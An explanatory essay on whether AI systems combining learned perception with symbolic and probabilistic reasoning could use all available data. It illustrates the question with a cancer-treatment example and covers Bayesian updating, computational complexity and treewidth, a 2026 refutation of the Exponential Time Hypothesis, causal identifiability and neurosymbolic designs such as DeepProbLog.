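# Could an AI that joins learned perception to general reasoning use all available data, and how soon?

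## The question and the terms it needs

Many AI systems work in two stages. First, a neural network, a program that learns from examples, turns raw material such as a photograph, a recording or a page of text into a description that a computer can use. Then a second part combines such descriptions with background knowledge and draws conclusions that none of them contains alone. Researchers have built limited systems of this kind since the 1990s and have proposed far more general ones. It is not yet known whether a general system could reason over all available data, rather than a selection that someone prepares for it, or when such a system might exist.

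Suppose a doctor is treating a patient whose bowel cancer has spread, and wants to know whether to change the drugs. The doctor needs to consider three sources of information together. Two scans, taken three months apart, show whether the tumours have grown. The patient's history includes a kidney problem, noted by a colleague nine years ago, that could rule out the obvious alternative drug. A few papers, among thousands, discuss tumours with this patient's particular mutation.

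Nobody reads all the available patient records and medical papers. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes available to emergency doctors at one American health system when a patient arrived. In 2022 the median was 359 notes, or 58,662 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. The count left out scan and laboratory reports, and everything written at other hospitals. PubMed, the free American index of biomedical literature, passed 35 million entries in December 2022, according to the National Library of Medicine's *PubMed Milestone* (2022).

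A small version of the doctor's assistant already exists. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to networks that process scans and tissue slides, to PubMed and Google, and to a store of about 6,800 medical documents. They tested it on 20 simulated patients and listed 109 points that good answers should contain. GPT-4 alone covered 30.3% of them, and the whole system covered 87.2%. But people had already done much of the work of finding the relevant patient data. Each history fitted on about a page, and the scans were single slices, most of which a radiologist had selected.

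### The parts of such a system

A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers, example by example, until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones. *Learned perception* is the use of such a network to convert raw input into descriptions for further use. In the system that Ferber and colleagues built, one network took an image of a microscope slide and output whether the tumour had a mutation in the BRAF gene. Another outlined a tumour on two scans, and a calculator used the outlines to work out that the tumour had grown by a factor of 3.89. Both results are short and definite, and a program with no access to the images can work with them.

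A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text. Most current models are trained further to reason in steps, call other programs and handle images. The perception and reasoning stages are less distinct in these models, because one network can turn a rambling referral letter into a list of facts and then draw a conclusion from the list.

A *symbolic rule* states in a formal language what conclusion follows from a set of conditions. For example, if a patient is allergic to penicillins, and amoxicillin is a penicillin, then that patient should not be given amoxicillin. The rule applies to every patient who meets its conditions, including patients unlike any seen before, and a pharmacist can read it and object to it. But it can be applied only after a person or another program has established that the patient is allergic.

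Often the facts are uncertain, and then a *probabilistic model* is more useful. It assigns probabilities to the ways things might be and to the evidence each would produce. Say the doctor puts the chance that the drugs have stopped working at 30% before the second scan. Say also that the scan network gives the output "growth" for 90% of patients whose drugs have stopped working, and for 20% of the others. If the output for this patient is "growth", the chance becomes

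0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66.

This revised figure, 66%, is the *posterior*, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. It is easy to calculate for one hypothesis and one scan, but a real record contains thousands of items, many of which depend on one another.

A *solver* is a program that searches for an assignment or a derivation that satisfies stated constraints. A cancer ward could use one to fit infusions to chairs, nurses and drug deliveries. In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, Forbus describes logistics solvers that handle millions of constraints and produce better plans than human planners do, far more quickly.

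The *reasoning layer* is the part of a system that does the combining. It may be a solver, a body of rules, a probabilistic model, a language model or some mixture, and the choice affects the results. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research* cites a test on clinical calculations in which purpose-built calculators cut the wrong answers of GPT-based systems from 64% to 4.8%. The language model still picked the calculator and explained the result, but the calculator did the arithmetic. Some designers rely more on explicit knowledge, as in the clinical tool built on 66 million medical facts in the University at Buffalo's *AI That Helps Doctors Think Smarter* (2026). A system that joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules is called *neurosymbolic*.

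### Two traditions

The idea of joining learned perception to general reasoning comes from their separate development in the history of AI. Symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence out of logic and explicit rules, dominated research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. One of its first programs, the Logic Theorist of 1955–56, proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Expert systems came later and applied knowledge that specialists had written down. One of them, MYCIN, used about 450 rules to diagnose blood infections and did as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors.

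MYCIN, however, relied on doctors to examine the patient and type in what they found. Engineers had to extract the rules for such programs from experts and maintain them by hand (Cyc, a project to write down common sense, took this furthest), and the programs failed when a case fell outside their subject. Forbus says the most spectacular reasoning programs start after "model formulation", when somebody has translated a messy situation into formal terms. That translation is a good part of the job in the cancer case.

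Neural networks are as old as symbolic AI, but most researchers thought them hopeless until about 2012, when large datasets and graphics processors made big networks practical. They quickly became the best method for recognising images and speech, but they reasoned poorly. Changing a few pixels could change the label a network gave a picture. One reading-comprehension system correctly answered "John Elway" to a question about a football game, then switched to "Jeff Dean" when experimenters added an irrelevant sentence to the passage.

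So each side had roughly what the other lacked. In VentureBeat's *AI Weekly cutting edge research promises to imbue AI with contextual knowledge*, Dario Gil of IBM argued for dividing the work between them, using the example of a question about a photograph of several objects. A pure deep-learning solution would need thousands of example questions and might still fail if the question were reworded. Gil proposed instead that one part recognise the objects and interpret the words, and another carry out the logic.

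The contrast fits the networks of the 2010s better than those of 2026. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which couples language models to a program that checks every step of a proof, has solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One can no longer say flatly that neural networks do not reason. The remaining dispute is over how much of the reasoning should happen inside the network and how much in separate software that people can inspect.

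### What counts as reasoning

Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, defines reasoning broadly enough to cover both traditions. In an interview with Creighton (2018), in *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences*, he describes it as combining pieces of information to draw conclusions or produce new information. Anyone who sees people in football kit kicking a ball around a pitch can tell that they are soccer players, and in 2018 a machine could too. If one of them then cycles down a city street, still in the kit, a person will still infer "soccer player", although the pitch, the ball and the team are gone. The person does this by combining what they see with background knowledge about who wears such clothes and how people get home from a match.

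Selman thought the systems of 2018 would probably miss this. The cyclist example is now too easy to be a useful test, but it still shows two features of Selman's definition of reasoning. The definition includes finding the best explanation as well as strict deduction, since the inference is uncertain and the rider might be going to a costume party. It also covers very short inferences like this one. Forbus, who also defines reasoning as combining facts to reach new conclusions, measures its depth in steps. "How old is the president of Germany?" takes two, one to find the person and one to find the age. The cancer question takes many more, and they draw on several kinds of knowledge.

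Selman measures progress by the number of facts a program can combine quickly. For the best reasoning engines, that number rose from 200 or 300 in the early 1990s to millions in 2018. It includes only facts already in a form the engine accepts. It doesn't measure how many facts could be extracted from scans and handwritten letters, or how many mistakes the extraction would introduce.

### Three readings of "all available data"

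People who ask whether a machine could reason over all available data can mean different things, and evidence that settles one version of the question may be irrelevant to another.

On the *reach* reading, a system uses all available data if it can fetch any item in the store. A tester can check this by drawing items at random, including awkward ones such as a faxed letter or a scan in an obsolete file format, and requesting each by name. The system passes if it retrieves every item in a form it can process. A well-made search engine might pass. The test does not require the system to look for the nine-year-old kidney note when the doctor asks only about cancer drugs.

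The *use* reading also requires the system to find whatever is relevant and use it reliably. To test this, the tester asks questions whose answers depend on known items, without hinting at where those items are. The answer should be right when the kidney note is in the record, change when the tester deletes the note, and stay the same when the tester adds a hundred irrelevant pages. The test gives a success rate for one kind of question at one size of store. The system meets the requirement only if that rate is high enough to rely on and stays that high as the store grows.

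Deleting and adding matter because a good score can hide odd gaps in what a system has learned. In the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Selman describes training a network on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Conventional planning programs could solve puzzles that took about a hundred pushes, while the network solved ones that took 1,500 to 2,000. Yet the network had no general notion of a corner, though human players learn in the first minute that a box pushed into one can never come out. It would push a box into a corner unless training had shown it a box stuck in that particular corner.

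On the *ideal* reading, the system weighs every item of data together with all the others, however slight its relevance, and makes no errors. Testing this requires knowing the correct posterior probability given all the evidence. In a small artificial world, an experimenter can set the probabilities, compute the posterior and check whether the system's answers match it on every question. Nobody knows the correct posterior for a real patient given the whole of medicine. An observer could still detect a failure, for instance if the system gave a different probability when the same evidence came in a different order, but could not confirm a success by observing the system.

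Data can be within reach and still go unused, as a discovery from the 1980s shows. Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, compared the titles of papers on fish oil with those on Raynaud's disease, a disorder of the circulation. As *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts, the Raynaud's papers linked the disease to thick blood and to platelets that clump together. The fish-oil papers described an ingredient that reduces both. Swanson connected these findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment. Any medical library could have supplied either set of papers, but the researchers in each field did not know of the other.

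Swanson called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge", and *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* lists several forms of it. One is a hidden refutation of a hypothesis, and another is a conclusion that nobody has drawn from two or more published premises, as with fish oil. A system that met the use reading would find both. A third form is the accumulated weight of many weak pieces of evidence. This comes closer to the ideal reading, because no single piece would look relevant enough to fetch.

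### Data that exist, data within reach, and facts nobody recorded

The word "available" also needs a careful definition, because some data exist but are closed to the system. The patient's old notes may be in another hospital's computers, and the law may forbid sending them elsewhere. Ferber and colleagues judged GPT-4 unsuitable for real clinical use under current rules, because it runs on a company's servers and patient data would have to be sent there. Such access depends on contracts, statutes and file formats, and better reasoning would not change it.

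Other facts are in no record at all. Perhaps the patient has been skipping tablets and has told no one, or perhaps no one has ever tried the two drugs together. In *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance* (1977), the library scholar Patrick Wilson describes the public stock of knowledge as both smaller and larger than what individuals know. It is smaller because much of what individuals know never becomes public, and larger because some of what is on record is known to no living person. A machine that worked through every record could do a lot to recover recorded knowledge that no living person has, but it could only infer what never became public, as one infers that the cyclist plays soccer.

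Inference can also show which fact is missing. Swanson used the fish-oil method to connect magnesium deficiency with migraine. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, stresses that such a result is a hypothesis that still needs independent tests, such as clinical trials. Clinical researchers later confirmed much of Swanson's work, but they had to make the observations themselves because the literature did not contain them.

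### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory is most directly relevant to the ideal reading. A proof about how much computation exact probabilities require holds for every machine that meets the proof's assumptions. Such proofs usually concern the worst case, though, and a hospital's problems may be easier. Proposed designs show how the parts could fit together and where their inventors expect trouble, but they remain untested until someone builds them.

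Controlled experiments can separate causes. If a system gives the wrong drug, an experimenter can replace the scan network's output with the correct description and see whether the error goes away. Such experiments usually require a small, simplified setting. Measurements of scale add what they leave out by recording how much material a system can take in or search, what resources this requires, and how accuracy changes as the amount grows.

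A working system proves that a task is possible under the conditions in which the system performed it. In October 2026 *Science* published a study of a Microsoft tool that diagnoses patients step by step and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. This result is strong evidence about similar cases, but much weaker evidence about whether the tool would find one decisive note in a chart as long as a novel. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of systems that combine scans with other patient data, advises treating benchmark gains as research findings until trials show a clinical benefit.

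We have only forecasts of when such an AI might arrive, including one Selman made in 2018. A forecast is evidence of what an informed person expected at the time, and its value depends on exactly what the person predicted and how accurate similar earlier predictions were. For example, a forecast of "human-level AI" may be about a machine that meets the use reading in most professions but falls far short of the ideal reading.

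## What theory says about reasoning from all the evidence

### Why use all of it

A conclusion drawn from part of the evidence can be wrong even when every step of the reasoning is sound. In *On the Application of Inductive Logic* (1947), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap turned this observation into a rule, the requirement of total evidence, under which anyone who applies probabilities to a real situation should base them on everything they know.

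The cancer patient shows why. The doctor started with a 30% chance that the tumour had become resistant to the drugs, and the scan output "growth" raised it to 66%. Suppose a blood test then shows a rise in a protein that tumours release. Such a rise occurs in 80% of patients with resistant tumours and 40% of the others, and within each group it is independent of the scan result. The chance of resistance becomes

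0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.79,

and changing the drugs looks sensible. Then a pharmacy record turns up. The patient has not collected any tablets since the first scan. The percentages above apply to patients who take their tablets. Without treatment, let us say, a tumour grows and releases the protein just as often whether or not it is resistant, so the 90% and the 80% now apply to both groups:

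0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.3.

The doctor's estimate of the chance of resistance is back where it started, and the doctor should find out why the patient stopped taking the tablets before replacing them. The pharmacy record matters only because it changes what the scan and the blood test mean. On its own, it is no evidence about resistance, since people who skip tablets are no more likely than others to have resistant tumours. A system that scored each document separately for its relevance to resistance, and read only those with high scores, would not have read the pharmacy record.

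In the 1950s, the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a question about Carnap's rule: if a probability based on the evidence in hand is already correct for that evidence, why look for more? The statistician I. J. Good answered in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) with a short proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

Take the doctor before the second scan, and rate the outcomes from 0 to 10. Staying on drugs that work rates 10, and staying on drugs that have failed rates 0. Switching rates 6 if the old drugs had failed and 4 if they had not. With a 30% chance of failure, staying has an expected rating of 7 and switching has 4.6, so the doctor stays. A doctor who scans first can switch after "growth" and stay otherwise. The expected rating is then

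0.27 × 6 + 0.14 × 4 + 0.56 × 10 + 0.03 × 0 = 7.78.

In general, write P(e) for the probability of a result e, and U(a | e) for the expected value of action a once e is known. Good's inequality is

Σ P(e) × max U(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × U(a | e),

where the sums run over results and each "max" picks the best action. On the left the reasoner chooses after seeing the result, and on the right before. The left side cannot be smaller, because a reasoner who has seen the result is still free to do what they would have done anyway.

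The theorem is about averages, so evidence can still harm individuals. In the example, 14% of patients have drugs that still work but a scan that wrongly indicates growth, and they do worse because of the scan. The theorem also assumes that the reasoner updates correctly, that observing something doesn't change it, and that observing takes no time or money. But reading a chart as long as a novel takes a doctor time, and it costs money to use a language model whose owner charges by the fragment of text. The reasoner then has to choose what to read, and Good's proof is no help with that beyond the advice to compare the expected gain with the time or money required.

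### The ideal reasoner, and why nobody can build it

Good's theorem takes the probabilities as given. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964), Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a way to get them from the data alone. He represented all the observations so far as one long string of 0s and 1s, a form that any digital record can take, including scans and letters. Every computer program whose output begins with that string is a possible explanation of the data, and what it prints next is its prediction. Solomonoff gave a program that is L bits long the weight 2^−L, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the share of the total weight held by programs that print 1 next.

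This method is the closest anyone has come to defining the ideal way to reason from evidence. It considers every computable hypothesis, uses every bit of data, and favors simple explanations. Solomonoff later proved that its squared prediction errors have a finite expected total, even over an endless future, if some program can calculate the probabilities of the process behind the data. The bound on this total is proportional to the length of the shortest such program.

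No computer can carry out this method. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually print the observed string. Some run for a long time before printing it, while others run forever without printing it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell the two kinds apart. A computer can get closer to the right values by running more programs for longer, but there is no way to compute how large the remaining error is. The weights also depend on the programming language, and this effect is negligible only when there is a lot of data.

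On its most demanding interpretation, then, the ideal reading is impossible for any machine, however fast. A weaker version is not ruled out, in which one fixes a list of hypotheses in advance, each with probabilities that a computer can calculate, and asks for the exact posterior over that list. This version ignores any hypothesis that is not on the list. For example, a medical model with no variable for missed tablets would have stayed at 79% even with the pharmacy record.

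### Which facts are relevant

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that nobody can draw a boundary in advance around the facts that matter to a question. Evidence for a belief may come from anywhere, so botany could in principle bear on astronomy. Fodor called this property being "isotropic". He added that the support for a belief depends on features of everything else one believes, such as how simple the whole set of beliefs is, and nobody can check those features one fact at a time.

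If Fodor is right, a program may miss something decisive if it searches only the part of a store that seems relevant, and may never finish if it searches everything. There is even more to check when items matter only in combination, as three did in the pharmacy example. A store of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs and 170 million billion triples.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had already named a narrower form of the difficulty the *frame problem* in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). Suppose a program that reasons in logic records that a patient has moved from ward 4 to ward 6. It can't conclude that the patient's blood group is unchanged unless some axiom allows it to. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, the programmer may need close to 100,000 axioms, each stating that a particular action doesn't change a particular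 property.

Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 that this narrow problem can often be solved with one axiom per property. Each axiom lists the actions that change the property, and every other action leaves it unchanged, so 1,000 axioms can replace 100,000. But the programmer must know in advance what can change each property, and Fodor objected that we often don't know this.

Probability theory gives a more general answer. In a *Bayesian network*, a kind of model that Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, each variable is a point, and arrows run from causes, or other direct influences, to effects. Once a program knows the values of a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents, no other fact can change that variable's probability, so the program can ignore the rest, even if there are millions. In the cancer case, "missed tablets" and "resistance" are both parents of "growth",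 so a program using the network would go straight to the pharmacy record. But it would do so only because someone had drawn an arrow from missed tablets to growth.

One can also object that Fodor sets the standard too high. People don't check botany when they do astronomy. For years, specialists on Raynaud's disease didn't check the literature on fish oil, and medicine still functioned. Far more evidence could in principle bear on a question than actually does, and a reasoner who finds nearly all the evidence that does is useful. I think this reply is sufficient for the use reading, which requires only a high success rate, but it doesn't help with the ideal reading.

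Language models have changed this debate more than any argument has. Training enables them to identify, with little computation, which facts are relevant to each other. For example, a model asked why a treated tumour has grown may well mention, without being prompted, that the patient might have missed some tablets. Fodor doubted that any known kind of computation could identify relevant facts like this. But there is no theorem about how often models fail to do so, so only experiments can show whether a particular model does it well enough.

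### What exact answers cost

Even if the relevance problem were solved, so that the variables and the arrows between them were known, a program would still have to calculate the probabilities. The direct method is to write down the probability of every combination of values. For n two-valued variables, this table has 2^n entries. Thirty variables need about a billion entries, and 300 need more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

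A Bayesian network avoids storing that table. If no variable has more than three parents, each needs at most eight numbers, so 300 variables need at most 2,400. But computing a posterior runs into the same problem, because the posterior is still a sum over all the combinations that fit the evidence.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) includes a three-switch puzzle that shows what such a sum involves. The rules are "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules, namely the four with switch 2 on and the one with switch 2 off and the others on. If each switch is independently on with probability one half, the probability that both rules hold is 5/8. If switch 2 is on with probability 0.1 and the others stay at one half, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325. *Weighted model counting* means adding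 up the probabilities of all the settings that obey a set of rules, and many programs for probabilistic reasoning reduce their problems to it.

Computer scientists have proved how hard these tasks are in general. Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, which *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists among the costs of neurosymbolic systems. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that asks how many solutions there are when any one solution is easy to check. Deciding whether a posterior probability in a Bayesian network exceeds some threshold is PP-complete. PP is the class of problems that ask whether more than half of a huge set of possibilities pass an easy test. A fast exact method for every case of either problem would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class that contains scheduling,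 route planning and thousands of other tasks with no known fast general method.

These are worst-case results, and some large networks are easy. For example, a chain of 1,000 two-valued variables, each depending only on the one before, is easier than a 30 by 30 grid in which each of the 900 variables interacts with its neighbours. A table of every combination of values in the chain would have about 10^301 entries. But a program can start at one end, calculate the second variable's probabilities from the first's, discard the first, and repeat this along the chain. Each step uses a table of four entries, and the whole calculation takes about 4,000 multiplications.

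The grid has fewer variables but needs far more computation. A program that sweeps across it can't discard a variable until it has processed all of that variable's neighbours. It therefore has to keep a table with an entry for every combination of values of a whole row of 30 variables plus the one it is working on. That comes to 2^31 entries, about two billion, and the program must update the table some 900 times. A good workstation can do this. With a grid of 100 by 100, the table would have about 2.5 × 10^30 entries, and no computer could store it.

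The two cases differ in their *treewidth*. To define it, sort the variables into overlapping groups and connect the groups in a tree. Every pair of variables that interact directly must share a group, and the groups containing any one variable must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, using the arrangement that keeps that group as small as possible. It is 1 for the chain and 30 for the grid. Standard exact methods take time that grows exponentially with treewidth but only modestly with the number of variables. Similar results hold for richer languages. *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs, via String Diagram Algebraisation* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2026) covers short programs that define probability models. Inference for these programs is even harder in general, but it takes polynomial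 time when each function in the program has small treewidth and the evidence is not extremely improbable.

One well-studied case suggests that exact reasoning is even harder in medicine than on the grid. QMR-DT, a diagnostic network from the early 1990s, connects about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings. In the network, two diseases that can both cause a fever are unrelated until the patient is known to have a fever. Then evidence for one makes the other less likely, just as missed tablets made resistance less likely. Every finding links its possible causes in this way. Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan reported in 1999 that, for a set of difficult diagnostic cases, standard exact methods would typically have needed tables over about 150 variables at once. Even this network left out treatments, genes and the passage of time.

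### A lower bound whose premise failed

For 17 years there was a strong reason to think that no cleverer method could cope with large treewidth. In *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference*, a report from Utrecht University, Kwisthout and Bodlaender (2009) proved that inference must be slow when treewidth is large, unless a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

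The proof turns constraint problems into Bayesian networks. Each variable in the problem becomes a variable in the network, with all its values equally likely. Each constraint becomes a variable that is true exactly when the constraint holds. A string of further variables combines these with "and", so the last one has a probability above zero only if some assignment satisfies every constraint. The string follows the tree of groups, which keeps the treewidth from growing by more than a constant factor. A fast method for inference would therefore also solve constraint problems quickly, which Dániel Marx had already shown would refute the hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, no method can handle all networks of size s and treewidth k in time s^g(k), where g grows more slowly than k / log k, even with an extra factor that depends on the shape of the network in any computable way. This leaves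 almost no room to improve on the known methods, which take roughly s^k.

The hypothesis itself concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each mentioning at most three variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that every method needs time 2^(cn) for n variables, for some fixed c above zero. That is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, with a proof checked in Lean, and the theorist Lance Fortnow described it two days later in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post. The algorithm takes time of about

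2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

for some constant C, and the fraction after n shrinks towards zero as n grows. An internal Claude model found another such algorithm, which also comes with a Lean proof, in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both algorithms count solutions as well as finding them, so they apply to probabilities directly.

Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's two methods with the three switches. Both rules involve switch 2, so one cannot count the two halves of the puzzle separately. The method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of (1 − T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3, which makes the count 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. That value and the line's slope, −2, give a count of 5 at T = 0, which is the right answer for the original puzzle.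 The full algorithm does this for huge puzzles, with curves in place of a line. There the parts still affect one another slightly, and the key step in the proof is a construction that limits the computation needed for three tasks at once: counting within each part, going through the possible effects of the parts on one another, and computing the slopes.

The Utrecht theorem still correctly shows that fast inference at large treewidth would refute the hypothesis. But because the hypothesis is false, the theorem no longer gives any reason to think such inference impossible. The same is true of Marx's bound for constraint problems and hundreds of other hardness results. These results may still be true, as Fortnow notes, but they need new proofs.

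The PP-completeness and #P-hardness results still hold because their proofs never used the hypothesis. Some results about treewidth also hold. Kwisthout and Bodlaender list one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who used other assumptions to rule out polynomial-time inference on networks of unbounded treewidth. This result is weaker than the Utrecht one because it excludes polynomial time without giving the exponent. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) recovers many bounds for graph problems, several in terms of treewidth, from a standard assumption about the difficulty of finding k mutually connected points in a network.

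An older conjecture could replace the hypothesis. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that no method solves satisfiability problems of length L in time 2^(L^0.99), or with any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because they shrink the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of L. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old bounds follow from the 1990 conjecture with a slightly smaller exponent, and that a version for counting problems works the same way. The result also applies to inference. A 3-SAT formula converts into a Bayesian network of proportional size, so the network's treewidth k is at most proportional to the formula's size. If the 1990 conjecture holds, no general method for exact inference can run in time 2^(k^0.99) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network.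 For anyone planning a system, this bound is nearly as discouraging as the one it replaces, though it also rests on an unproven conjecture.

The new algorithms change nothing in practice. Dias and Lima traced the constants in OpenAI's sharper proof. For formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable, the running time it guarantees is worse than that of trying every assignment, unless the total number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm just tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Anthropic's algorithm does better for some special formulas. But in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that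 even an improved version overtakes the best earlier methods for general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

Marra and colleagues note that the solvers engineers use can handle some problems with millions of variables. They could do so even while the hypothesis stood, because practical problems often have structure that worst cases lack. These solvers learn a new constraint from each dead end they reach, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat that method. The October results are a good reason to distrust claims that theory proves no machine can ever do something quickly, but they don't make a faster diagnosis more likely.

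### What watching cannot settle

Unlimited computing power would still leave some questions open. For example, records of 1,000 cancer patients might show that 390 of the 500 who take a certain food supplement are stable after a year, compared with 210 of the 500 who don't. Should doctors recommend the supplement?

In one causal model, the supplement works. It raises a patient's chance of being stable from 42% to 78%, so if all 1,000 patients took it, about 780 would be stable. In another model, the supplement has no effect, but fit patients are more likely to take it. Half the patients are fit and half are frail, and 90% of the fit and 30% of the frail stay stable whether or not they take it. The users are 400 of the 500 fit patients and 100 of the 500 frail ones, so 360 fit users and 30 frail users are stable, or 390 in total. Among the non-users, 90 fit patients and 120 frail patients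 are stable, or 210 in total. Both models fit the records exactly, but in the second, giving everyone the supplement would leave 600 patients stable, the same as now.

More records of the same kind would not help, since the two models give every such record the same probability, and by Bayes' rule the odds between them would not change. Solomonoff's method might give more weight to whichever model has the shorter program, but that preference would come from the method's starting weights and not from the patients' records. A machine could satisfy the ideal reading in this case and still be unable to advise the doctor.

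Pearl and others have worked out when observation is enough to determine a causal effect. The effect is *identifiable* if every model consistent with the assumed causal diagram and the observations implies the same effect of the intervention. If the records included fitness, and fitness were the only common cause, the supplement's effect would be identifiable. Among the fit, 90% of both users and non-users are stable, and among the frail, 30% of both are. The supplement therefore has no effect, and a careful reasoner could find that out without treating anybody. If no one recorded fitness, or anything that could stand in for it, someone has to run a trial that assigns the supplement at random.

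This affects all three readings, because all three are about using existing data. Doctors and governments often want to know what would happen if they took a particular action, and recorded data, however extensive, don't contain the answers to some of these questions.

### What approximation buys

Exact inference takes too much computation when many variables depend on one another in complex ways, so real systems approximate it. The simplest method is simulation, in which a program draws imaginary patients from the model, keeps those whose records match the real patient's, and calculates what share of them have resistant tumours. With 10,000 matches, an estimate near 30% is usually within one percentage point of the exact answer, however many variables the model has.

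If only one imaginary patient in a million matches the real chart, the program has to draw ten billion to get 10,000 matches. Matches become rarer as the chart gets longer, so including all the evidence, as Carnap and Good tell us to, makes the calculation harder. Better sampling methods draw matching cases more often, and they often work well. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even estimating a posterior to within any fixed error below one half is NP-hard in the worst case, so no method can always work well unless problems in NP turn out to be far easier than almost anyone believes.

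Another approach gives up precision but keeps a guarantee. Marra and colleagues describe counting methods that maintain certified lower and upper bounds on the answer and narrow the gap for as long as the user is willing to wait. Such bounds can be enough to make a decision. With the ratings used earlier, switching drugs is right whenever the chance of failure is above 50%, so a doctor who knows that it lies between 55% and 90% can switch without calculating further. On a badly tangled problem, though, the bounds may still be 5% and 95% when time runs out.

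A program can also do the heavy computation in advance. It may compile the rules into a circuit that answers each later question quickly, though the circuit may grow exponentially large. Or it may train a neural network on many simulated cases until the network can estimate posteriors directly, which researchers call *amortised inference*. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would depend on this. The network answers quickly, and the same training serves every question, but the user has no assurance that a particular answer is accurate. Marra and colleagues advise checking the quality of such approximations on the task and the kind of data in question. A network that estimates well for typical patients may be badly wrong for one with a rare mutation, an old kidney problem and many uncollected prescriptions.

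## Designs that hand recognised symbols to a separate reasoner

The calculations in the cancer example began with facts such as "growth" and "missed tablets" already written as symbols. A real system has to extract those symbols from a scan or a pharmacy letter before a reasoner can use them. Engineers have built three main kinds of system that do this. In the first, a programmer writes the rules once and neural networks supply the facts. In the second, a language model writes new rules and facts for each case. In the third, a neural network proposes the steps of an argument and a separate program checks them.

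### Neural predicates

The best-known system with fixed rules is DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve, Luc De Raedt and colleagues presented in *DeepProbLog* (2018). It builds on ProbLog, a language in which a programmer writes logical rules and assigns probabilities to some of the facts. DeepProbLog also lets a neural network supply these probabilities, and a fact that gets its probability this way is called a *neural predicate*.

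The standard test is to add two handwritten digits. The program's one rule is that the sum is Z if the first image shows the digit a, the second shows the digit b, and a + b = Z. For each image, a network outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. Suppose it gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 7, and the second a probability of 0.9 of being a 2 and 0.1 of being a 3.

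To find the probability that the sum is 3, the program lists every way of satisfying the rule, which are 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. It multiplies the two probabilities within each way and adds up the results:

0 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0.72.

The same method gives 0.18 for a sum of 9, 0.08 for 4 and 0.02 for 10.

Multiplying is correct only if the network's uncertainty about one image is independent of its uncertainty about the other. Suppose one person wrote both digits with the same ambiguous stroke, so that they are either both 1s (0.8) or both 7s (0.2). A program that multiplies gives a sum of 8 a probability of 0.32, although that sum is impossible. The programmer can fix this by adding the writer's habit to the rules as a common cause of both digits. Marra and colleagues stress that DeepProbLog's rules can express such connections, and that the programmer chooses whether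 a particular program assumes independence.

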